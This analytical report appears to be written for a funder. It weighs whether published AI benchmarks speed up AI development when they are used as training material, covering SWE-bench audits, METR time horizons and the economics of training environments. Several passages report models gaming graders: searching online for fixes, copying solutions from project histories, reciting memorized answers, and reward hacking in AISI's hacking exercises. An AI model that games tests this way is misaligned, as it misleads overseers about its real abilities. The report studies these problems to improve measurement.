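Open Philanthropy would accept human graders, while the builders usually want automatic ones, and their top priority was a grader that a model can't fool. One interviewee warned that a model might search for the solution online or look up later versions of the code that already contain the fix. An agent with a browser and a whole computer has more ways to cheat than a model answering a question, so a whole task can take more work to grade reliably. Component tests have a similar problem. Luo and colleagues observed models guessing the right answer to multiple-choice questions after faulty reasoning, and training then rewards them for it.

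Human grading makes reinforcement learning slow, but developers can train models in other ways. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that a developer can train a model to imitate a single good attempt, which is practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. If experts have graded an agent's attempts at a whole-task test, developers could use the best ones as examples.

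Ajeya Cotra thought whole tasks could be used in such ways too. According to her report *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*, she told the 47 people she surveyed before the 2023 call that she expected better measurements to bring superhuman AI sooner. One of her concerns was that researchers could use the measurements to improve their training methods. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive about the call or leaned that way.

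### Component tests as training material

There is strong evidence that component skills are easy to train on. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics and coding were the first subjects for this kind of reinforcement learning and remain the most common. Mathematics tasks are particularly easy to make because they often need no software environment, only a question and an answer that a program can check. GSM8K came with a training set of 7,473 problems, more than five times the size of its test set.

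Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The speedup coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. One of the three measures combined mathematics benchmarks, mostly made up of self-contained questions. Another was METR's estimate of how long a task models can complete, which is based largely on software work. Progress therefore sped up on both component skills and longer tasks. Epoch AI thinks the common factor may be that programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes both fields natural targets for reinforcement learning.

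Developers can train on a component test that has also helped governments judge risk. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) describes a biology example that used two question sets from LAB-Bench. SeqQA asks about DNA and protein sequences, such as how many fragments an enzyme would produce, and LitQA2 asks about findings in scientific papers. Most of the researchers worked at FutureHouse, which had created LAB-Bench. They trained an AI agent on 500 published SeqQA questions and 149 from LitQA2, and gave it tools for handling DNA sequences or searching papers.

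The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that solved only 1% of the SeqQA questions. A component test, like a whole task, can be too hard to train on. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 2,841 successful attempts by a larger model. They then had it practise and learn from its own successes, which added another 14 percentage points on SeqQA. Similar training raised its LitQA2 score from 30% to 72%, about the same as the human experts' score.

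The agent correctly answered some questions that the researchers had kept off the public internet, so it had learned more than the published answers. But it did worse on the new SeqQA questions than on those it had practised, which suggests that what it learned was partly specific to the practice questions. When the small model tried each SeqQA question 32 times and its most common answer was used, it beat an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

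Developers also train models on security exercises. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists cybersecurity among the subjects of the models' training environments.

### What the training carries over to

What else the model learns matters more than how easily a developer can raise the score. If training on a test improved only the score, a funder worried about speeding up AI would have little reason to mind that the test was easy to train on. One company founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. These are opinions from people in the industry, but the experiment with linked problems supports the point about transfer. Training on single problems raised the model's score on single problems to 87% but barely improved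 its score on longer chains.

The untrained model solved 83% of single problems. If success on each problem were independent, it would have solved about 69% of pairs and 57% of chains of three, but it solved only 35% and 20%. The model also had trouble carrying a result from one step to the next, and training on separate problems did not fix this.

Training on chains carried over to other material. On AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. On a set of logic puzzles, training on chains raised the score from 23% to 47%, while training on single problems lowered it to 12%. But the score on geometry problems fell slightly, from 3.7% to 2.6%. This is the closest comparison of the two kinds of training, but the model was small and the chains were artificial. The chains also listed the problems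 in order, so the model did not have to work out the steps.

Whole-task training has also carried over to other tests in more realistic settings. After its training at the simulated retailer, GLM 4.6 improved by 4.5 percentage points on a benchmark of calling software functions, 7.4 on another company's customer-service tasks and 6.8 on long tasks with many kinds of software. In *AgentMercury* (2026), models trained on artificial business scenarios that were not modelled on any of the test benchmarks improved in seven of eight areas of business work that were new to them. Neither project trained a comparable model on the separate skills, so these results don't establish that whole-task training transfers better than component-skill training.

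Component training can also help with a whole task. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided bug repair into separate exercises because training agents on the full task often became unstable when attempts ran to dozens of steps. Their model practised finding the right files, editing the code and writing tests that expose a bug. For reinforcement learning, they focused on editing and test-writing, and set aside any problem the model failed in all 16 attempts until the model had improved. They then trained it on about 5,000 examples of agents attempting whole repairs. Working as an agent that chose its own steps, the resulting model solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

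The component exercises probably helped more here because the skills were harder for the model than single school problems had been for Qwen. The result also makes a funder's choice between the two kinds of test less clear, because much of the practice material came from full repair tasks in SWE-Gym and a similar collection. A developer can cut a whole task into component exercises and train on those even when the full task is too hard. Building a whole task from component questions takes more work, because someone has to supply the setting and the links between steps.

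### Whether SWE-bench counts as a whole task

A defender of the claim could object that SWE-bench is not a whole-task test, so its use in training is weak evidence against the claim. The agent starts from a finished bug report, while a software engineer also has to plan features, agree on requirements, write tests, review other people's work and maintain existing code.

There is good evidence that skill at one part of a software job doesn't guarantee skill at the rest. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports on a benchmark that includes writing tests for real software. The top scores there were in the mid-40s, although the best models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The scores are on different scales, but the failures also suggest a gap in skill. Agents often wrote tests that looked thorough but would have passed on broken code.

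A task can also be easier in an isolated setting than on the job. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares agents on eight office tasks, both in a simulation of a whole company and in small environments that experts built around each task. Agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria in the company simulation and 76.7% in the small environments. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points, so the effect could be small or large.

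The objection is therefore fair about what SWE-bench measures, but it does little to support the claim about training. An agent repairing a bug has to find the fault and link many steps itself, which was supposed to make a test hard to train on. Developers have since begun training on more of an engineer's job. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were beginning to include the tools engineers use, such as GitHub, a task tracker and a code editor. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a way to make tasks in which an agent has to build working functions that depend on several parts of a program. The method needs only the source code, not a bug report or human fix. Reflection trained Beam on tasks that involve adding features as well as on changes taken from real projects. Even writing tests can be trained automatically. Yang and colleagues rewarded their model for a test only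 if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired version.

Office work is also becoming a source of training tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides from a brief. One founder expected the next environments to cover end-to-end tasks across several web pages and programs. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system that writes tasks for desktop software, each with a program to grade it, and can produce about 35,000 candidate tasks a day. The tasks cover the same ten kinds of application as OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and many involve spreadsheets, documents and presentations.

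Not all tasks produced in such numbers are useful. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) started with 14,399 command-line environments and kept about 3,500, after removing those with faulty instructions or graders and those that a capable agent couldn't solve. Long tasks have more places for such faults, so developers may have to discard a larger share of them than of short questions.

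Some whole tasks remain difficult to train on. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests that current systems may still be unable to complete the hardest long software projects, such as writing a compiler for the C language that works as well and as fast as the ones programmers use. Developers could still train on parts of that project before any model completes it, because a program can test a compiler's output and measure its speed. Work that depends on taste or judgment is harder to grade. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a project's tests, and the tests don't show which of them are better engineered.

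Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 with a grading agent that compared the solutions in each group and rewarded the better ones, even among those that had passed every test. Grading took about 13% of the reinforcement-learning computation for the larger model. This method lets a developer train for good engineering to the extent that the grading agent can recognize it.

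## What scores on economically valuable tasks still say about real work

Once developers have trained on a kind of task, a higher score on it can have several causes. A model might repair the calendar program that rejected 29 February because the original fix was in its training data, or because it has practised on thousands of similar bugs. The tests might accept a poor repair. Or the model might have become better at software work in general, which is what matters to anyone forecasting AI's effect on jobs or on the speed of AI research. Evaluators need evidence beyond the score to tell these causes apart.

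### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, and OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that 59.4% of those 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

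The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the Python project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One task came from a pull request that fixed three separate problems in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three even though the issue describes only one.

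The faulty tasks are about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already scored 80.9%. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because faulty tests are more likely to turn up among tasks that a strong model keeps failing.

A second problem was that the models remembered some answers. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

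To test how widespread such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns per task to draw out details. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from its ID number alone. A model that can recall a fix under persistent questioning may not use it when it attempts the task normally.

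Tests that reject correct work make a model look weaker than it is, while fixes the model remembers from training make it look stronger. OpenAI used the score to track dangerous capabilities, and for that purpose underestimating a model is the worse error because it gives false reassurance. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### Eight months of SWE-bench Pro

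Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages and requires longer pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, added the benchmark to its public dashboard to help ground discussions of AI safety, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew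 its recommendation of the benchmark.

That estimate makes the top score hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so to reach 80.3% it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests that accept an incomplete fix can't explain all of these passes. By the engineers' count, lax tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the model would have needed at least 14.4 points from broken tasks. So the best models passed some tasks whose requirements were missing, misleading or unreasonably strict. They may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered them.

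Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An independent audit described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That is fairly close to OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks, which come to about 23–25% of the benchmark when tasks with lax tests are excluded.

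Both benchmarks have these faults because their creators built them from issues and tests that programmers wrote for each other, often in the middle of a long discussion. A test meant to check one change may reject other good solutions. Many of the training environments described earlier come from the same kind of records, so developers have probably trained models on tasks with similar faults. Such training would reward a model for guessing what a hidden test requires.

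### Memory, practice and ability

Memorization probably explains little of the rise in scores on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI questioned models about its tasks as before and found fewer and milder signs of exposure, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Faulty tests can't explain the rise by themselves, because the tests were just as faulty when the best score was 23.3%. The remaining explanations are copying, practice on similar tasks and real improvement, and OpenAI's audit doesn't show how much each contributed.

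Comparing scores on an old test and a harder new one of the same type can reveal the effect of practice. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained SWE-2 by further reinforcement learning on the open model Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs. On version 2.1, SWE-2 scored 92.8%, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (91.4%) and GPT-6 Astra (89.9%). On version 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3%, while the others scored 55.8% and 57.9%.

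Judged by the older scores alone, the three models looked about equally good. This could be because they had trained heavily on jobs like those in the older version, or because that version had become too easy to separate good models from better ones. In either case, a score above 90% was a poor guide to how a model would do on harder work.

The training still seems to have taught SWE-2 something general. SWE-2 outscored Kimi K3, the model it was trained from, by 4.5 percentage points on the older Terminal-Bench and 5.8 on the newer one. It also led by 6.2 points on a harder coding benchmark released seven weeks later, but Cognition made both SWE-2 and that benchmark, so this result isn't an independent check.

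Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) takes up the same problem. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, which might reflect a general ability or might only mean that companies buy training data for every subject before each release. Epoch AI has some evidence of general ability. Models have improved at puzzles from a game it hasn't named, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. In another of its tests, models write large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure that the improvement extends to work that is hard to check.

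### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers of a software project can judge a fix by the standard it would have to meet in practice. In a March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for more work, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

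They also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. To allow for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with acceptable solutions to 34% of the tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points). METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of those changes didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

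The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted only slightly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected changes had only quality problems. The gain from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Benchmark scores also seem to have risen faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence is weak because the difference barely exceeds the margin of error when METR includes only models that were the best of their time.

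METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests. These changes covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected acceptable work on only one of them. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in most of the tasks it examined. The two results seem to conflict, but OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a change that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for other reasons.

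The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the first review. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, which made the review less realistic, but they also overlooked missing tests, which favoured the models. All five models are now more than a year old, so maintainers may reject a smaller share of passing work from today's models.

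### Developers and the software they release

Acceptable code is useful only if it saves someone time. In a 2025 randomized trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without help. The later study suggests that maintainers would have rejected half of those solutions. That would make the slowdown a little less surprising, because developers would have spent some of the time they saved checking and repairing the code.

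The result no longer applies to current tools. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), new data in February 2026 suggested that more recent models do speed developers up. But METR could no longer measure the speedup reliably, because some developers refused to join the study or left out tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The data therefore probably understate the benefit.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to define. If a developer supervises three tasks for three hours and finishes all of them, each took three hours by the clock but one hour of the developer's time. METR is changing how it runs these studies and exploring other approaches, such as automatically analyzing the records that coding agents leave.

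Faster coding also doesn't lead to an equal increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Before a release, people still have to decide what to build, review the code and make the parts work together. If AI speeds up only the writing, these other steps come to take up most of the time. Teams may also put more changes into each release, so the number of releases could understate their output. Still, a forecast of finished software based on coding activity alone would have been far too high.

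### Stricter graders

GDPval, from OpenAI, is one of several newer benchmarks that try to measure finished work more directly. Professionals wrote its tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. Keeping the tasks private reduces the chance that models have seen them, and a reviewer can accept a good solution that no test author expected. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

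The Remote Labor Index takes real projects from freelancing platforms, and human graders compare the AI system's work with what a freelancer delivered for the same project. This is a harder standard than partial credit for completed steps, because a system might do most of a job well and still produce something worse than the freelancer's work. Epoch AI also mentions a café that an AI agent owns and runs, and expects more such tests, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks.

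FrontierCode is closest to METR's maintainer study. Cognition released the first version in June 2026, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described it as the first benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. For the second version, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. They also wrote the grading criteria.

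Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains that the instructions leave many requirements unstated, as a colleague's request might. A model may have to find other places in the program with the bug it was asked to fix, or an existing function that does the job. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the one the project adopted, often because reviewers found small errors in the original, so remembering the published fix may not be enough.

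A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. A model's overall score is therefore not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. For example, a model that met the essential criteria in half the tasks and averaged 91% on those would score 45.5% overall.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Second score as a share of the first |
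|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

These are Cognition's results from October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the highest score in its comparison.

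The eight models' scores spanned 11 points on version 1.1 and span 28 points on version 2.0. The top two scored about four fifths as high as they had on the earlier version, while Kimi K3 scored two fifths as high. The larger tasks and unstated requirements evidently expose differences that the older version did not.

Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own models, which gives it an interest in the results. Yet its own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth on the new version, possibly because Cognition had developed it with FrontierCode 1.1 as a target. But SWE-2 also fell far behind the leaders on the harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Cognition didn't make, so it may simply be weak at difficult work in general.

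### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A percentage on a benchmark has no obvious meaning outside it. METR's time horizon converts scores into a more familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The model may need only a few minutes for the same tasks.

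METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which drops gradually from near 1 for short tasks to near 0 for long ones. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the time horizon and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If β were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 80% of two-hour tasks but only a third of 16-hour tasks. The horizon for 80% reliability is therefore much shorter than the one for 50%.

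METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading too much into these numbers. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who supply the times are new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to what a new employee or contractor might do in eight hours. Someone who knew the project could be much faster. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

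The original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote that it had become very hard to tell models of different ability apart.

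METR's newest results come from a larger and harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, the uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 estimate equalled about 13 months of progress.

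*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, makes the harshest criticism of the method. It points out that the times for each task in the original set came from about three people, mostly recruited through METR's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that few could expect to win, so they had little reason to hurry. When METR compared such contractors with its own engineers on issues from METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast. About a third of the tasks in the largest part of the set had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

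These problems affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every human time were too long by the same factor, the true horizons would be shorter but would double just as fast. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor-of-5 error would shift the dates by about eight months, and a factor-of-18 error by about 15 months. Witkin replies that the error is unlikely to be the same for every task. If experts save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, the true growth is slower than in METR's graph. That is possible, and METR's confidence intervals don't cover it, because METR calculates them as if the human times were exact.

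Evidence from inside the companies suggests that the error is larger for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios were constant, performance on real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half, but Naam calculates that the gap has been growing, which would make the delay longer. His benchmark figures are extrapolated from Epoch AI's index of many tests, not measured directly by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

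### Judging whether AI can do AI research

These tests matter most for the risk that AI systems will take over AI research and greatly speed up their own development. Epoch AI says this is hard to test directly because the most important research takes place inside companies that outsiders can't easily observe, and because a realistic experiment may need more computing power than an evaluator can afford.

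Coding tests cover part of the work, and some of their weaknesses matter less for this risk than for forecasts about jobs. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read, but a researcher can learn just as much from an experiment with untidy code if the result is correct. An attacker can also use untidy code, since nobody else has to merge it. METR found that half of the passing changes were unacceptable, but a risk assessor should discount a score by less than that. The changes that didn't work still count against the models, and untidy code would slow down research that builds on it over several months.

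Researchers also have to choose which experiments are worth running, and METR has found current models much weaker at this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests in METR's November report. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Rapid progress on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about progress on this kind of work.

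It would still be a mistake to wait for models to pass the judgment tests before worrying, because research could speed up a great deal with people choosing the experiments and AI doing the rest. METR examined Anthropic from the inside to find out how much research had already sped up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

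The comparison of rates behind that judgment relied partly on an index of benchmark scores. Those scores could show that progress had sped up, but not that AI research assistants were the reason, because more computing power or better human ideas might have had the same effect. To identify the cause, METR needed evidence from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way, and outsiders can't check which interpretation is right.

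## Whether a published test adds to what developers would train on anyway

A published test, like the evidence Anthropic redacted, could help other developers move faster, but only if it gives them something they would otherwise lack. If they could easily write or buy similar tasks, publishing the test does little harm, even if every developer trains on it.

### The price of replacing a suite of tasks

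The interviews by Barber and Denain give a rough idea of what replacement would cost. Several interviewees put the usual price of a training task between $200 and $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. The table compares that sum with the cost of 500 tasks, the number in SWE-bench Verified.

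| Kind of task | Price per task | 500 tasks | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned, low end | $200 | $100,000 | 0.01% |
| Commissioned, high end | $2,000 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Commissioned, unusually complex | $20,000 | $10 million | 1% |
| Generated bug with a written issue | about 5 cents | about $24 | almost nothing |

The last row uses the costs Yang and colleagues reported for SWE-smith, their collection of deliberately damaged programs, but leaves out the 20 hours of work one author put in.

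Developers who train on free tasks still pay for computing, which Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates at about $2,400 per task during reinforcement learning. At that rate, getting ordinary tasks for free would save a developer between 8% and 45% of the combined cost of the tasks and the computing.

Developers also seem to order far more training material than test material. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that it received 10 or 20 times as many requests for reinforcement learning as for benchmarks. That is one person's impression of one company's orders, and the $1 billion figure for Anthropic's budget comes from a report about discussions. But even if the real budget were a hundred times smaller, 500 tasks at $2,000 each would make up only a tenth of it.

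Publishing a test gives its tasks to every developer at once. If ten companies would each have paid $1 million for them, they save $10 million in total. But a published test can't give a developer tasks that its competitors don't have. Two founders said that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as shared rights, which suggests that developers value exclusive tasks more.

These figures describe the market since 2025. Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, before the current wave of reinforcement learning, which Barber and Denain date to OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Estimating what SWE-bench added therefore means estimating how long developers would have taken to arrive at the same method without it.

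Before SWE-bench, GitHub's records were already public, and a 2014 collection called Defects4J had paired real faults in Java programs with tests that expose them. Somebody would probably have applied the idea to language models before long. Nobody has measured how much sooner SWE-bench made this happen, but even a few months could matter more than the price of any 500 tasks, because so many developers went on to use the method.

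### Comparison, attention and cheaper training

A published benchmark attracts effort because it can show the public which company's model is better, which a private collection of tasks can't do. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) reported in *SWE-bench Multimodal* that the best score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 3% to 43% in about a year. They also found that developers had fitted some agents very closely to the benchmark.

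The researchers tried to adapt four leading open-source agents to bugs in JavaScript programs. One of them, AutoCodeRover, relied on Python analysis tools and on knowledge of the specific repositories in SWE-bench. Another, Agentless, fixed none of the development bugs until the researchers wrote a new parser for it and changed its instructions.

Some of the effort that a benchmark attracts raises scores on that benchmark and does little else. This makes the score less informative, but it also means general progress speeds up less than you would expect from the score. Developers would have put plenty of effort into coding even without SWE-bench, because the market for it is huge.

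Developers with little money have more to gain from published material than the leading companies do. Yang and colleagues released SWE-smith's tasks, rollouts and trained models to make it easier to start research on coding agents. They had stronger models make 17,906 attempts at the tasks to produce training examples, with a limit of $2 per attempt, so the attempts cost at most about $36,000. Including the cost of making the tasks, they spent less than $40,000, plus the computing for training, to bring an open model to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The environments take up 295 gigabytes, and they estimate that the same number of tasks made by SWE-bench's method would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

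The released rollouts are especially useful to companies behind the leaders. One founder told Barber and Denain that such companies tend to prefer training by imitation, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

Zhao and colleagues later trained a small open model to 64%, when the best model of any kind scored 80.9%. They also trained on two older collections in the same way. SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym, which has about a twentieth as many tasks but takes them from real issues. They concluded that models learn more from real tasks than from generated ones. If so, generated tasks that cost five cents each can't fully replace a published suite of real ones.

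Help of this kind doesn't improve the best models, but it matters for risks that depend on how many people have a capable model, especially one they can download and use without the developer's safeguards.

### Christiano's estimate and how agents turned out

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about models' capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. He thought a better understanding could realistically cut risk by tens of percent, because companies that underestimate their models take too few precautions and governments respond to capabilities they know about. He expected outsiders to learn the most, since people who work with the models already have a good sense of what they can do.

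He also argued that speeding up agents costs less than it seems, because easy improvements made now are no longer available later. He guessed that accelerating progress by one day in this way would slow later progress by half a day. A day later on would be worth about twice as much, because researchers would have more powerful systems to study and governments would be paying more attention. If *c* is the share of the time that comes back and *v* is the value of a later day compared with an early one, the net effect of one day's acceleration is

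*cv* − 1

With Christiano's figures, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1, or zero. He was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9, which, with *v* at 2, give anything from a loss of one early day to a gain of 0.8 early days. He thought the later day might be worth much more than double, which would favour acceleration. He still discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

Some of Christiano's premises about agents have held up better than others. He expected agents to work in steps that people could understand and would approve of, and he considered systems trained end to end more dangerous than agents. Agents do still write out much of their reasoning and their commands, which is how OpenAI could see GPT-5.2 recalling a detail of a Django release. But developers now train agents by reinforcement learning on whole rollouts, and the grader usually scores only the result.

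He also wrote that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job. That now looks wrong, because models cheated in AISI's hacking exercises and the environment builders worry about graders that models can fool. Barber and Denain report, though, that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

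He also assumed that companies were spending billions on models and perhaps only millions on agents, so a later rise in agent spending would bring a burst of progress. Spending on agents has since risen steeply, as he expected. Nobody can tell whether earlier work made the burst smaller, because nobody can see what would have happened without it.

Christiano named two main ways that information speeds up progress: attracting investment and helping researchers see what to improve. He thought most of the effect came through investment. He was writing before SWE-bench existed, which may explain why he did not discuss developers modeling training tasks on the tests themselves.

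His guess of 5 to 10 times could still be right, because it was about information on models in general and did not rely on the special case for agents. But he was particularly positive about sharing information whose main downside was faster progress on agents, and that position is now much weaker. A funder also has to count a downside that he left out.

### What safety researchers thought in 2023

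Ajeya Cotra ran her survey before the 2023 call to find out whether informed people would want to stop it. She chose relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would have been a slim majority, at 25 of 47. First reactions were more divided, as 16 people liked the idea immediately and 11 felt torn.

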